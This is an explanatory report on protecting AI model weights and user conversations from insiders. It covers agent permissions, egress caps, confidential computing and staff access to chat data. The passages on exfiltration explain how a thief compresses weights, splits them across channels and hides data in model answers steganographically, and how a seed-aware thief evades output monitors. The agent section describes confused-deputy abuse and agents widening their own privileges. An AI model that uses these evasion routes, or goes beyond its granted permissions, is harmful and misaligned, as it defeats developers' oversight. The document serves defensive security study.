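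Screening can also turn into suspicion of people from particular countries. AI companies depend heavily on immigrants, and a background check that counts relatives in China as a warning sign would flag many honest researchers. It would also miss anyone who steals for money or a new job at an American competitor. The US Department of Justice ended its "China Initiative" against economic espionage in February 2022, after critics said it treated people of Chinese origin unfairly.

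Managers could also use the same logs to find out who has spoken to a journalist or a regulator. Someone outside the chain of command should therefore have to approve any investigation of a named employee, for the same reason that engineers need approval to open the weights. At SL4, RAND also calls for clear instructions on where to report suspected illegitimate access, including to the FBI if a senior company official is involved.

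Mistrust also weakens security. Colleagues notice many of the warning signs, but they may keep quiet if they think reporting a friend's troubles will get the friend dismissed. Staff will probably report debts or threats sooner to a programme that offers help than to one that only punishes.

### Agents that act under someone's login

Software agents increasingly do work that used to require an employee's own access. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents run at a time on its most-used internal platform. If an engineer logs in with a security key at nine and starts an agent, the agent may read files and run programs all day with her permissions, even though the key verified only that she was present at login.

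If the log records both a developer's actions and her AI agent's actions under her name, an investigator can't tell whether she opened a file herself or the agent opened it after misunderstanding her. She can also blame the agent for something she did.

A malicious employee can use an AI agent to exceed their own permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain give a hypothetical example in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. A company lets an agent write to files across its devices to install updates. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to and nothing checks the insider's permissions. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem.

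The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each AI agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A registry lists every approved agent and its role, and services refuse any agent or key not on it. Logs can then record which agent acted, for whom and for what task. Services also check permission again at each request, because an agent checked only at startup could keep its access after someone had withdrawn permission.

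Agents get only the permissions their task needs, and their credentials expire when the task ends. They can't change their own privileges, and they can't pass authority to another agent without an expiry time and a record of the handover. They can't write to logs, and a human must approve any request to delete one. System designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, since an agent that made that decision could exempt its own actions.

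The agencies base this advice on security principles and hypothetical scenarios, not on measurements of how well it works. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An AI developer whose agents write the code for its next model can hardly follow that recommendation, so it has more need of the others.

Human approval is practical for only a small share of agents' actions. If 30,000 agents each made one request an hour and each request took a minute to judge, 500 people would have to review requests constantly, and they would soon approve them by habit. The guidance suggests having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions and adding a human for high-risk ones. But the two-person calculation assumes independent approvers, and copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake or fall for the same trick. Anthropic was more cautious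 in 2025, using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

### Permissions for a task that changes

The permissions an agent will need are hard to predict, because it works out the steps as it goes. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan. An agent diagnosing a failed training run could read the error logs or load the whole checkpoint. If it loads the checkpoint, every permission it asks for may be necessary for that plan, even though the task could have been done without any of them.

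They express the rule formally. Let G be the permissions the agent currently has, and A(π) the permissions that a plan π requires. Among the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should look for one where

A(π) ⊆ G

which means that the plan needs nothing outside G. If there is no such plan, the agent can ask for a specific extension or propose a more modest result. The agent may have to look around before it can compare plans, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. To spare people repeated requests, a system could also reuse an approval for later steps that stay within the original decision.

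A permission can lose its limits when one program passes it to another. For example, suppose a user lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential that authorizes the agent to send mail, without specifying the message or recipient. The mail service would accept that credential even if the agent sent the summary to Bob. Similarly, the contractors' API key would not have given them access to Mythos Preview if it had worked only for their assigned task. A shorter expiry would have helped less, because they could have exploited the flaw again to get another key.

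Limits set on each agent separately may also fail to limit what the agents do in total. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises one purchase and an agent that delegates it to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Both agents stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. Similarly, if an engineer starts ten agents and each stays within the engineer's download cap, together they can download ten times what the engineer was allowed. The remedy is a shared allowance from which each agent must reserve its part before acting. Each reservation must happen in a single step so that two agents can't claim the same remainder.

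Some proposed systems never give the agent the credential. A separate program holds it, checks each request against what the user approved, and carries out approved operations itself. A tricked agent therefore cannot reveal the credential. It may still have data that it read while its permission was valid, and revoking the permission does not remove that data.

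## Letting people use weights without copying them

Revoking an engineer's permission to read a weight file does not delete a copy she has already made, so it is safer to let her use the model without ever giving her the file. Many systems grant permission to use a model and permission to read its weights together, so an engineer who can load a model on an ordinary server can usually copy it too. A restricted interface separates these permissions. The software takes her request, runs the model on a machine whose files she cannot open, and returns the result.

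### Gathering the copies first

A restricted interface protects only the copy behind it. If a researcher keeps another copy on a separate server for experiments, a thief can take that one without going through the interface. RAND warns that less secure copies leave the weights open to theft even if security is comprehensive everywhere else. The developer therefore has to find every copy, delete those nobody needs and move the others to a few places under central control.

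A training run that saves a checkpoint every three hours for three months leaves about 700 copies of the weights unless somebody deletes the old ones, and the last few are nearly as valuable as the finished model.

At SL2, RAND allows weights only on servers, never on laptops, and expects the developer to block stray copies or search its network for them regularly. At SL3, the weights stay in a small number of centrally managed locations, with perhaps one copy each for training, research and the public service, and employees can't simply make another. The machines that store the weights don't also run less secure software. They don't share hardware with other organisations, whereas machines rented from a cloud provider often do.

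### What each task needs to see

Answering queries from the public requires the least access. RAND suggests an interface that accepts only text and returns only tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model produces one at a time) or the model's raw scores for each possible next token. Most evaluations can use the same interface. Even this interface can reveal something about the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that recovered a model's exact final layer through its public interface alone, though one layer is a small part of a large model.

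Fine-tuning also requires gradients, which show how a small change in each value would affect the model's error. During training, a program calculates them by comparing the model's output with the correct output, then working backwards through the layers. For trusted researchers, RAND proposes two functions. One takes numerical input and returns the output of the model's final layer. The other takes gradients for that output and returns gradients for the input. With these, a researcher can train small components that attach to either end of the model without seeing the model's internals. To change the weights themselves, she can send her training examples to the server, which makes the update.

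Interpretability research is the hardest kind to do through an interface because it studies the values inside the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. One token then produces two megabytes of internal values, and a 500-token answer produces a gigabyte. A researcher could run her analysis on the server and take out only the results, but she often has to explore those values before she knows what to analyse. Somebody would also have to rewrite the existing tools, which need to read the weights.

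A function can reveal much more than its designer intended. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight, which a program can call repeatedly until it has the whole file. RAND also points out that letting engineers run the model with an error measure they choose can expose the weights. Whoever reviews an interface therefore has to consider what it would reveal over many uses.

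### Three ways to restrict access

At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access even for authorised users and offers three alternatives. The first is a set of functions, like those above, that the security team has reviewed and certified as hard to abuse.

The second lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but limits how much output can leave. RAND suggests a total below 1% of the size of the weights per year, which is 10 gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. In one of its two examples, a server releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year, which is still about nine times as fast as anyone can read text. In the other, each researcher has a monthly quota of one gigabyte and there are at most 50 accounts. Together they could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the model, far above the suggested 1%. A thief using one account would need 83 years to take the whole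 file, but an intruder who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months.

The third is an isolated network, where engineers can do whatever they want with the weights but can't take any data out. The computers have no outside connections and no working USB ports or Bluetooth, and guards stop people from bringing electronic devices into or out of the room. This suits work that can't be done through reviewed functions. Its security depends on people being unable to memorize or write down much of a terabyte, and on searches finding every device. The recorder in OpenAI's conference room was the size of a thumb, and RAND expects searches to get harder over time.

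### Capping what leaves

An egress limit is a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time. The research server above has one, and a developer can also put one on a whole data centre. The time needed to steal a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would take about 13 minutes to leave at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

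| What the thief sends | 10 gigabits a second | 100 megabits a second | 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file at 16 bits per weight (1 terabyte) | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits (250 gigabytes) | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |
| Weights compressed 16-fold (62.5 gigabytes) | 50 seconds | 83 minutes | 6 days |

A slower theft gives the developer more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume that the developer has the same probability p of detecting the theft each day, so a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. If p is 1%, a 93-day theft succeeds 39% of the time and a six-day theft 94% of the time.

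By May 2025 Anthropic had egress controls, which can block traffic when a system sends out an unusual amount of data. It listed them among its protections against thieves who do not work for a state. Anthropic expected that its limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to get the weights out undetected, even for an attacker who had compromised much else, so they were not yet that low. The company also said that it had to work out how data leaves its internal systems to set the limits.

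At SL4, RAND wants hardware to enforce the cap, for instance through low-capacity cables. An administrator can change a software setting remotely but has to visit the data centre to change a cable. The suggested cap is 5% of the size of the weights per year across all connections. For a one-terabyte model, that comes to about 13 kilobits a second, roughly 80 times slower than the rate in the last column of the table. A research server could work within this cap, but a service that answers millions of people could not.

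### What weakens a cap

A thief who compresses the weights first has less to send. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file. One reason is that many models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, and a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide a dangerous capability. Brown and colleagues have since compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression. After some retraining, the model lost 1.6% accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They suggest that a 70-billion-weight model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals rather than on a test of the recovered model. They also recommend watermarking the weights, which takes few resources and is a reasonably robust way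 to trace a stolen copy.

A thief can also use several channels at once. A hundred servers sending 1 megabit a second each can together send a terabyte in 22 hours, so the developer has to cap their combined rate. The same applies to accounts on a public service. RAND suggests a limit of around 100 tokens a second per login. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, so one account would need some 150 years to receive a terabyte, but a thousand accounts would need 54 days. The developer therefore has to monitor total traffic across accounts as well as traffic within each one.

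The service's own answers are the hardest traffic to limit because companies have to let them out, often hundreds of gigabytes a day according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). A thief who controls the server can hide data in the answers by choosing among equally plausible words (steganography). The answers still read normally and the hidden data adds nothing to the volume of traffic, so a cap on volume can't block these answers without also blocking ordinary ones.

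Network limits don't stop anyone with a portable drive either. Brown and colleagues leave physical insiders out of their threat model. RAND addresses them at SL4 by having the developer remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, and ban phones, laptops and memory sticks near the weights.

### The experts' dispute over output limits

RAND reports a heated debate among its experts about output limits. Some argued that limits are extremely useful for preventing theft and need not restrict legitimate work much. Others claimed that limits are ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

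The two groups may have been thinking of different systems. A low cap barely hinders researchers who use a server to read text and look at graphs. On a public service, the cap has to be at least as high as the volume of legitimate answers, which may be enough for a thief to copy the weights out. Compression also weakens the optimists' case, because a cap that looked safe for the full file may be too high for a file one-sixteenth of the size.

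But a developer can compress its answers too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) studied how small an answer can get if both ends of the connection have a language model. An ordinary compression program reduces most text to about a third of its size. A language model can reduce it to about a tenth because it is good at predicting the next word, and asking for a succinct rewrite first brings that down to about 3%. If every answer left the data centre at 3% of its original size and a small model outside unpacked it, the developer could set the cap about 30 times lower, though users would get the succinct rewrite instead of the original answer.

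In the most extreme method tested, a small model drafts an answer, sends a larger model ten yes-or-no questions about it and then revises the draft. Only the ten replies, one bit each, have to leave the protected server. Depending on the test, the small model then solved 7% to 72% of the problems that it had failed but the larger model could solve. However, on most tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions, so much of the gain came from the extra thinking and not from the larger model. The method is still a poor substitute for sending the larger model's full answer.

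### Checking answers for hidden data

A developer can also check whether the answers leaving a server are the ones the model would have given. A model picks each token partly at random, using a number called the seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and predict nearly every token. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and comparing the answer with the predicted tokens can reveal the changes.

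Rinberg and colleagues designed a system that does this in three steps:

1. The gateway between the model and the public logs each prompt and answer, along with the seed.
2. A separate, isolated server re-runs a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model. The thief must not be able to predict which ones.
3. The security team investigates answers that differ too much from what the trusted copy predicts.

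Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating one, because the server can process a finished answer in a single pass but has to write a new one token by token.

The match is never perfect, since AI chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, about 2% of tokens could come out more than one way even on an honest server, and a careful thief could hide data in those tokens. Rinberg and colleagues therefore used 500 prompts and open models with 3 to 30 billion weights to calculate the most information that answers could carry and still pass the check. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity, which would slow the theft more than 200-fold. A one-day theft would take over 200 days, and by then a rival might have published an equally good model.

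The paper gives two different false-alarm rates for this result, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. If these are rates per token, a service that produces a billion tokens a day would get either 10 million or 100,000 false flags daily. The design also works only if nobody has tampered with the logs or the checking server, so an insider who administers either could defeat it, which is another reason to separate duties. By itself the system detects leaks but doesn't stop them, although a developer could hold back each answer until it passes the check.

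Rinberg and colleagues left developers to decide how many odd tokens should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 rule classes as dangerous. This policy raised false alarms in at least 98% of harmless streams of 250 answers and never caught the simpler of the two attacks they tested.

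Their replacement gathers evidence across many answers. For each answer, the monitor sets A to 1 if a token differs from the prediction at a point where the model's two leading candidates were not nearly tied, and to 0 otherwise. Rounding differences seldom change a token at such a point. The monitor also needs q, a cautious estimate of how often harmless answers have A = 1, which it gets from trusted traffic. It keeps a score that starts at 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by:

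1 + λ(A − q)

Here λ controls how much one answer can move the score, and it depends only on earlier answers. If A is 1 more often than q predicts, the score grows. On harmless traffic the score does not tend to grow, and a theorem from probability theory limits the chance that it ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 to 0.5%. Allowing for a possible error in q raises this limit to 1%. The monitor keeps seven such scores, each with a different definition of "nearly tied", and averages them. The guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the servers resemble those used for calibration.

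The new monitor raised no false alarms in the tests. In every simulated stream, it caught a thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. A thief who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties. On one model, the monitor always caught this thief at a leak of 0.026 bits per token, but on another it never did within 250 answers, even at 0.030.

A leak that slow is useless for stealing a large model. A thief whose accounts received a billion tokens a day would need about 700 years to collect a terabyte. But a 256-bit encryption key could leak in fewer than 9,000 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect small secrets. Both studies of output checking, which Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote, tested open models rather than a company's live service.

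### Why encryption leaves a running model exposed

Encryption protects weights when they are not in use. At SL2, RAND asks developers to encrypt stored weights with keys of at least 256 bits, keep the keys in a dedicated management system, and never send unencrypted weights over public channels. A thief who steals a disk or intercepts a transfer then can't read the weights without the key.

To run the model, however, the processors have to multiply the actual numbers, so the server decrypts the weights into its memory. An administrator who controls the server may be able to read them there. That person could work for the developer or for the cloud provider that owns the machine.

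### Confidential computing

Confidential computing processes data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted against the machine's own operators. The usual sequence is:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents other software on the machine cannot read. For a large model, the area has to include the AI chips as well as the main processor.
2. As a program loads into the area, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of its code. Changing even one character gives a different fingerprint.
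3. The developer's key server sends a fresh random number. The hardware signs the number and the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. This is attestation, proof of which code is running.
4. The key server checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
5. If it finds a match, it sends the decryption key for the weights over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.
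6. The program decrypts the weights there, runs the model and returns only the answer.

RAND is stricter about the key, and says the hardware should generate it inside the protected area and store it nowhere else. It also says the approved program should be able to output only the model's response, not the weights or the key.

Attestation proves which program is running but not that the program is safe. If an insider gets a program that copies the weights onto the approved list, the key server will send it the key. Protection against insiders therefore depends on careful review of that list, which more than one person needs to approve. Confidential computing helps most against people who run the machines but don't control the code, such as a cloud provider's staff.

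In published tests, confidential computing only modestly slows the running of a finished model. In a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chip, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of under 7% on most typical language-model queries and almost none with larger models. The delay came mainly from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the AI chip. Some of the researchers worked for Phala Network, which sells confidential computing. The result is also little guide to the slowdown when training a model across thousands of chips.

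Physical attacks are a bigger problem. In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They extracted secret attestation keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors, using physical access to the server's memory and equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge the proof in step 3 and receive the decryption key outside any protected area. The team showed that this also undermined attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD don't count such physical attacks among the threats their products protect against, but a developer would want to keep the weights from data-centre technicians, who can physically reach the servers.

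RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights. But in the middle of that year, RAND described it as not ready for production and noted that the versions on AI chips had no protection against physical attacks. Microsoft made confidential machines with H100 chips generally available in September 2024, but TEE.fail suggests that at least until late 2025 the technology did not meet RAND's condition that the hardware resist physical attacks. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted for their 2026 agenda ranked implementing confidential computing fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, which suggests that much of the work remained.

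### A sealed module for the weights

The same specialists gave eighth place to another hardware project, a tamper-proof module built specifically to hold model weights. Gekker and colleagues describe it as something for the field to design and build. In 2024, RAND called for research into similar devices, which it considered necessary for running a public service at SL5. No company appears to have announced one that can run a frontier model.

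The idea comes from the hardware security modules that banks use to protect encryption keys. These modules perform calculations with a key but never release it, and many erase the key if somebody opens the case. A weight module would similarly run a language model, accepting a prompt and returning an answer without releasing the weights.

The difference in scale makes this much harder. A 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 30 billion times larger. The module would also have to contain enough AI processors to run the model, along with their power supply and cooling. When any of this hardware broke down, a technician couldn't open the module to repair it without destroying the contents, so the developer would have to replace the whole unit and load the weights again. Reloading would require another copy of the weights and a secure way to transfer it, and an insider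 might attack either.

As a less ambitious step, RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for every connection between the weights and the outside world to pass through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. This hardware accepts only requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it. It would protect an ordinary server from many software attacks, but not from someone who can physically open the server.

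A sealed module would work better for serving the public than for research. Interpretability researchers would still need access to the model's internal values, so the developer would probably keep another copy for them on an isolated network, and that copy would be easier to steal than the sealed one.

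## Staff access to user data

Caps on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights but do little to slow the theft of user conversations, which take up much less space. At 1 megabit a second, it would take about 11 hours to copy out a million conversations of 5 kilobytes each (5 gigabytes in total), compared with 93 days for a terabyte of weights. Even under the cap of 400 kilobytes an hour on RAND's research server, someone could take 80 conversations an hour.

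A single conversation can be worth stealing, whereas a thief needs most of a weight file, or at least a well-chosen part of it. User data are also harder to keep in one place than weights, because the same conversation may be stored in the main database, a backup, an error log, a queue of flagged chats and a contractor's labelling tool, each with its own administrators.

A leak of conversations also harms different people than a leak of weights, which deprives the developer of something it paid for. Users whose conversations leak may lose their savings, their jobs or, in some countries, their freedom. The developer bears only part of this harm, so it has less reason to spend money on prevention than its users would like.

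### What insiders have done with user data

The clearest recent case comes from outside AI, at Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange. In May 2025 the company revealed that criminals had bribed its overseas support agents to share customer records. Weiss and Roberts (2025) reported that the breach could cost it as much as $400 million. The agents copied data that they could already see. Nobody broke into the company's systems, according to Help Net Security's *Coinbase suffers data breach, gets extorted (but won’t pay)* (2025). The criminals wanted a list of customers to contact while pretending to be Coinbase.

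*Coinbase data breach impacted 69,461 individuals* (Paganini, 2025) reports that the criminals also demanded $20 million from the company. The number of people affected was under 1% of Coinbase's monthly customers, but by the highest estimate the breach cost about $5,800 per person affected.

SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase suffers data breach, exposing customer information to hackers* (2025) reports that the thieves got names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and images of identity documents. They got only the last four digits of Social Security numbers, and the bank account numbers they got were masked. Masking limited the damage because the corrupt agents could not sell digits they had never seen.

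A network limit would not have stopped agents who photographed their screens. Ten agents who each photographed 200 records a shift would capture 69,461 records in 35 shifts.

A government may want data on only a few users. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Found Guilty of Acting as an Agent*, a Saudi official gave him a watch that Abouammo later valued at $42,000. Abouammo then repeatedly looked up private information about several accounts, at least one of which belonged to an influential critic of the Saudi royal family. The official paid $100,000 into a Lebanese bank account in the name of Abouammo's father, and another $100,000 after Abouammo had left Twitter.

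A jury convicted the former Twitter employee in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other charges. He received a sentence of more than three years, which an appeals court later told the trial judge to reconsider (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee's Saudi Spying Case*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court overturned his obstruction conviction (Raymond, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*, 2026). The justices held that prosecutors should have brought the charge of falsifying an invoice in Seattle, where he did it, rather than in California (*Supreme Court Sides With Convicted Saudi Spy in Venue Fight*, Bloomberg Government, 2026, quotes the opinion). The ruling concerned where to hold the trial and cast no new doubt on whether he passed on users' information.

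Prosecutors also accused a Twitter engineer, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He left for Saudi Arabia before anyone could arrest him. An alarm triggered by the number of accounts an employee views might have caught him, but it would probably have missed Abouammo, who looked at only a few.

Some insiders misuse their access to user data without selling it. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an employee of Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had watched thousands of recordings from cameras belonging to at least 81 women. The commission said Ring could not tell how many other employees had done the same because it had not monitored which employees watched which recordings.

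### What staff of AI services have seen

No AI service appears to have publicly confirmed that an employee spied on its users or sold their conversations. In the known cases, people saw private material because their job required it or because of a mistake.

In August 2025, four contract workers who reviewed chats with Meta's AI told Business Insider that users often shared their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The workers, who worked through the platforms Alignerr and Outlier, found unredacted personal data more common in Meta's projects than in similar ones for other clients, according to Fortune's (2025) account of the report. One worker said nearly 70% of chats contained personal data, according to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*. Some users had sent selfies or sexually explicit pictures. In some projects, Meta supplied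 the user's name, location and hobbies so that the workers could judge how well the AI tailored its answers.

These contractors did what Meta paid them to do, and Meta acknowledged that it reviews conversations to improve its AI. But a reviewer who took a bribe could have handed over a lot of user data.

In March 2026, a Meta engineer followed inaccurate advice from an in-house AI agent, and the resulting wrong setting meant that engineers without permission could reach large amounts of company and user data for almost two hours. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that "no user data was mishandled".

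In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, an analytics company it used, and taken the names and email addresses of some customers of OpenAI's programming interface (API). Stricter rules about which OpenAI employees may read conversations would not have prevented this outside attack.

### Does anyone have to read it?

Staff at an AI service read user data for five main reasons, most of which don't require a full conversation linked to the user's name.

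| Reason | Does a person have to read the text? | Does that person need to know whose it is? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigating abuse | Sometimes, to confirm what software has flagged | Not until the reviewer has decided that it is abuse |
| Fixing a fault | Rarely, since error codes and invented conversations are usually enough | No |
| Customer support | Seldom, since most questions concern logins and payments | Yes |
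| Labelling answers for training | Yes, if the aim is to collect human judgements | No |
| Answering a legal demand | Yes, to check that the company hands over only what the order covers | Usually |

The table separates permission to see a customer's identity from permission to read their conversations, which companies often grant together. A support agent needs to know who the customer is but usually doesn't need the conversations, while a contractor who grades answers needs the text but not the name. If the company gives each of them only the permission they need, someone who bribes one of them gets much less information.

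Staff access is hardest to limit in abuse investigations. A classifier may flag a novelist's murder scene and a real threat for the same reason, and a person should read the text before the company closes an account or calls the police. Fixing faults can also require user data, since some faults appear only with the exact text a user typed. The engineer can then ask the user for permission, as long as the user is available and the fault can wait.

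### What the companies say about who may read

OpenAI tells consumer users of ChatGPT that a limited number of authorised employees and outside service providers may read their content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support or troubleshooting, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. The company says it limits access to people who need to know, logs every access and trains those who have it. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information "that you would not want reviewed or used".

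By default, Anthropic employees cannot read consumers' conversations. One exception is when a user agrees to share them while giving feedback. Another is when the company needs to review them to enforce its usage policy, which only designated members of its Trust & Safety team may do. If a user lets Anthropic train on their chats, a small number of people involved in model training can also see them after software has separated them from the user's ID, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*.

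In 2025, Google told Gemini users in its privacy notice that human reviewers, some from other companies, read a portion of chats. Google separated those chats from users' accounts before review and could keep them for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals.

These statements describe which jobs involve reading conversations but not how much staff read. "A limited number" could be 20 people or 2,000. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says in these policies how many conversations its staff open in a month, how many of those staff work for contractors, or how often the company catches someone looking without a good reason. Users also can't tell whether "cannot access" describes a technical barrier or a rule for employees. Outsiders could check much of this if companies published the counts and let an auditor compare them with the logs.

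### Tickets and the customer's approval

A company can start by not giving support agents or engineers standing access to conversations. Just-in-time access works for user data as it does for weights, and the system can also limit it to the account named in an open support ticket and the parts of that account that the problem involves.

Requiring a support ticket to open a user's account would have made Abouammo's searches harder, because the critic of the royal family had presumably not asked him for help. The rule does less to stop a bribed support agent. An agent who handles 40 customers a day sees about 10,000 accounts in a year of 250 working days, each with a valid ticket, so the company also has to mask any data the agent doesn't need.

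Requiring the customer's approval is stricter than requiring a colleague's. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval send an engineer's request to the business whose data it concerns, and the engineer must wait for someone there to approve it. That person has a reason to refuse, which a colleague may not. But the provider can bypass the customer in emergencies or to meet legal demands, and it can't ask a customer it suspects of a crime for permission to investigate.

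Chatbot companies could offer consumers the same choice with a button that gives support staff access to one conversation for a day. A spy could then no longer open a particular person's chats without that person's agreement, though many users would press the button without reading the terms.

### Removing the name

Pseudonymisation means replacing a person's name, email address and account number with a code. It works well for tables of numbers and much less well for conversations, where people describe themselves. If a user mentions living in a town of 50,000 people and doing a job that one person in 1,000 does, about 50 people fit the description. If the user also mentions an illness that affects one person in 100, the expected number falls to half a person, so those three facts may well be enough to identify someone.

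People have been identified from much shorter text. In 2006 AOL published some 20 million searches by about 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the *New York Times* soon traced user 4417749 to a woman in Georgia from her searches. In the Meta case, according to The Hans India, one chat held enough detail to trace the user within minutes.

Software can also strip identifying details from the text itself. OpenAI (2025) says its Privacy Filter tool can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private individual's contact details. But even an excellent filter is likely to miss something in a long chat history. If a year of chats contains 50 identifying details and the filter has an independent 98% chance of catching each one, there is a 64% chance that it misses at least one.

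Pseudonymisation is useful because it stops a reviewer from looking up a neighbour or a politician by name, but it offers much less protection against a reader who wants to work out who wrote the text.

### Returning only totals

Staff can answer many questions about users without reading individual conversations. For example, if a product team wants to know what share of people use the chatbot for tax advice, software can analyze the chats and report the share.

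Anthropic uses a system called Clio to extract general patterns from user conversations. Clio removes private details and reports a pattern only if enough conversations share it. The employees who study the results do not see raw conversations.

Even with a minimum group size, an analyst can learn about one person by comparing two totals. Suppose an analyst asks how many of a hospital's 500 staff discussed depression and gets 41, then asks the same about everyone except one nurse and gets 40. Both groups are large, but the difference reveals that the nurse discussed depression. To prevent this, a system has to block such overlapping questions or add small random errors to its totals. Totals also don't identify individual accounts, so an abuse team can't use them to decide which account to close.

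### Deleting sooner and checking the log

A company can also keep data for less time. OpenAI says it deletes cleared chats within 30 days and may keep a copy of a temporary chat for up to 30 days. If a service kept only the last 30 days of conversations instead of three years, a thief who copied everything once would get less than 3% as much, but an employee who copied new conversations every week would still get nearly all of them.

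OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, or if it has already separated the chat from the user's account. In May 2025 a US court hearing the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. This duty lasted until late September, so users who deleted conversations that summer could not rely on OpenAI to remove them within 30 days.

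An auditor can compare the access log with the support tickets. An agent who opened 50 accounts in a day but handled only 30 tickets should have to explain the other 20. For its most capable models, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* promises businesses a log that reviewers can't alter or suppress, and eligible organisations can get their own record of who looked at their data. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a similar record for consumers. Adding one would cost little and would be an improvement, since users know better than any auditor whether they asked for help on a given day. The company would have to delay the entry while it investigated someone.

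### Servers that operators cannot read

Even with all these controls, somebody at the company could still read a conversation. Apple and Google have built servers meant to prevent any employee from doing so.

In June 2024, Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, a system for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Before sending a request, the phone checks that the server runs software whose fingerprint appears in a public log, and it encrypts the request so that only such a server can read it. The server deletes the request after answering it. Apple left out the remote login that administrators normally use to inspect a faulty server, and it publishes the software so that outside researchers can look for flaws. The request also passes through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address. An Apple insider who had compromised one server would therefore have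 trouble directing a particular person's requests to it.

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It uses confidential computing to apply the same idea to Google's own AI chips, and Google says that even its own staff cannot see the data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Google and found, among other things, that the timing of traffic through the relay might help identify users in some conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once.

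Both designs are much stronger than a written policy, because an employee who wanted to break the rules would have to defeat the hardware or get altered software past public inspection. Users still have to trust the company that makes the chips. The servers are also easiest to build for requests whose data doesn't need to be kept afterward. A chatbot with a searchable history has to store conversations, and the operator is prevented from reading them only if the encryption keys are kept on the user's own devices. If the user loses those devices, the company may be unable to recover the conversations.

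A server that nobody can inspect also hides misuse.

### The case for keeping conversations

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of business customers' prompts and answers for its most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Until then, many of those customers had zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has responded.

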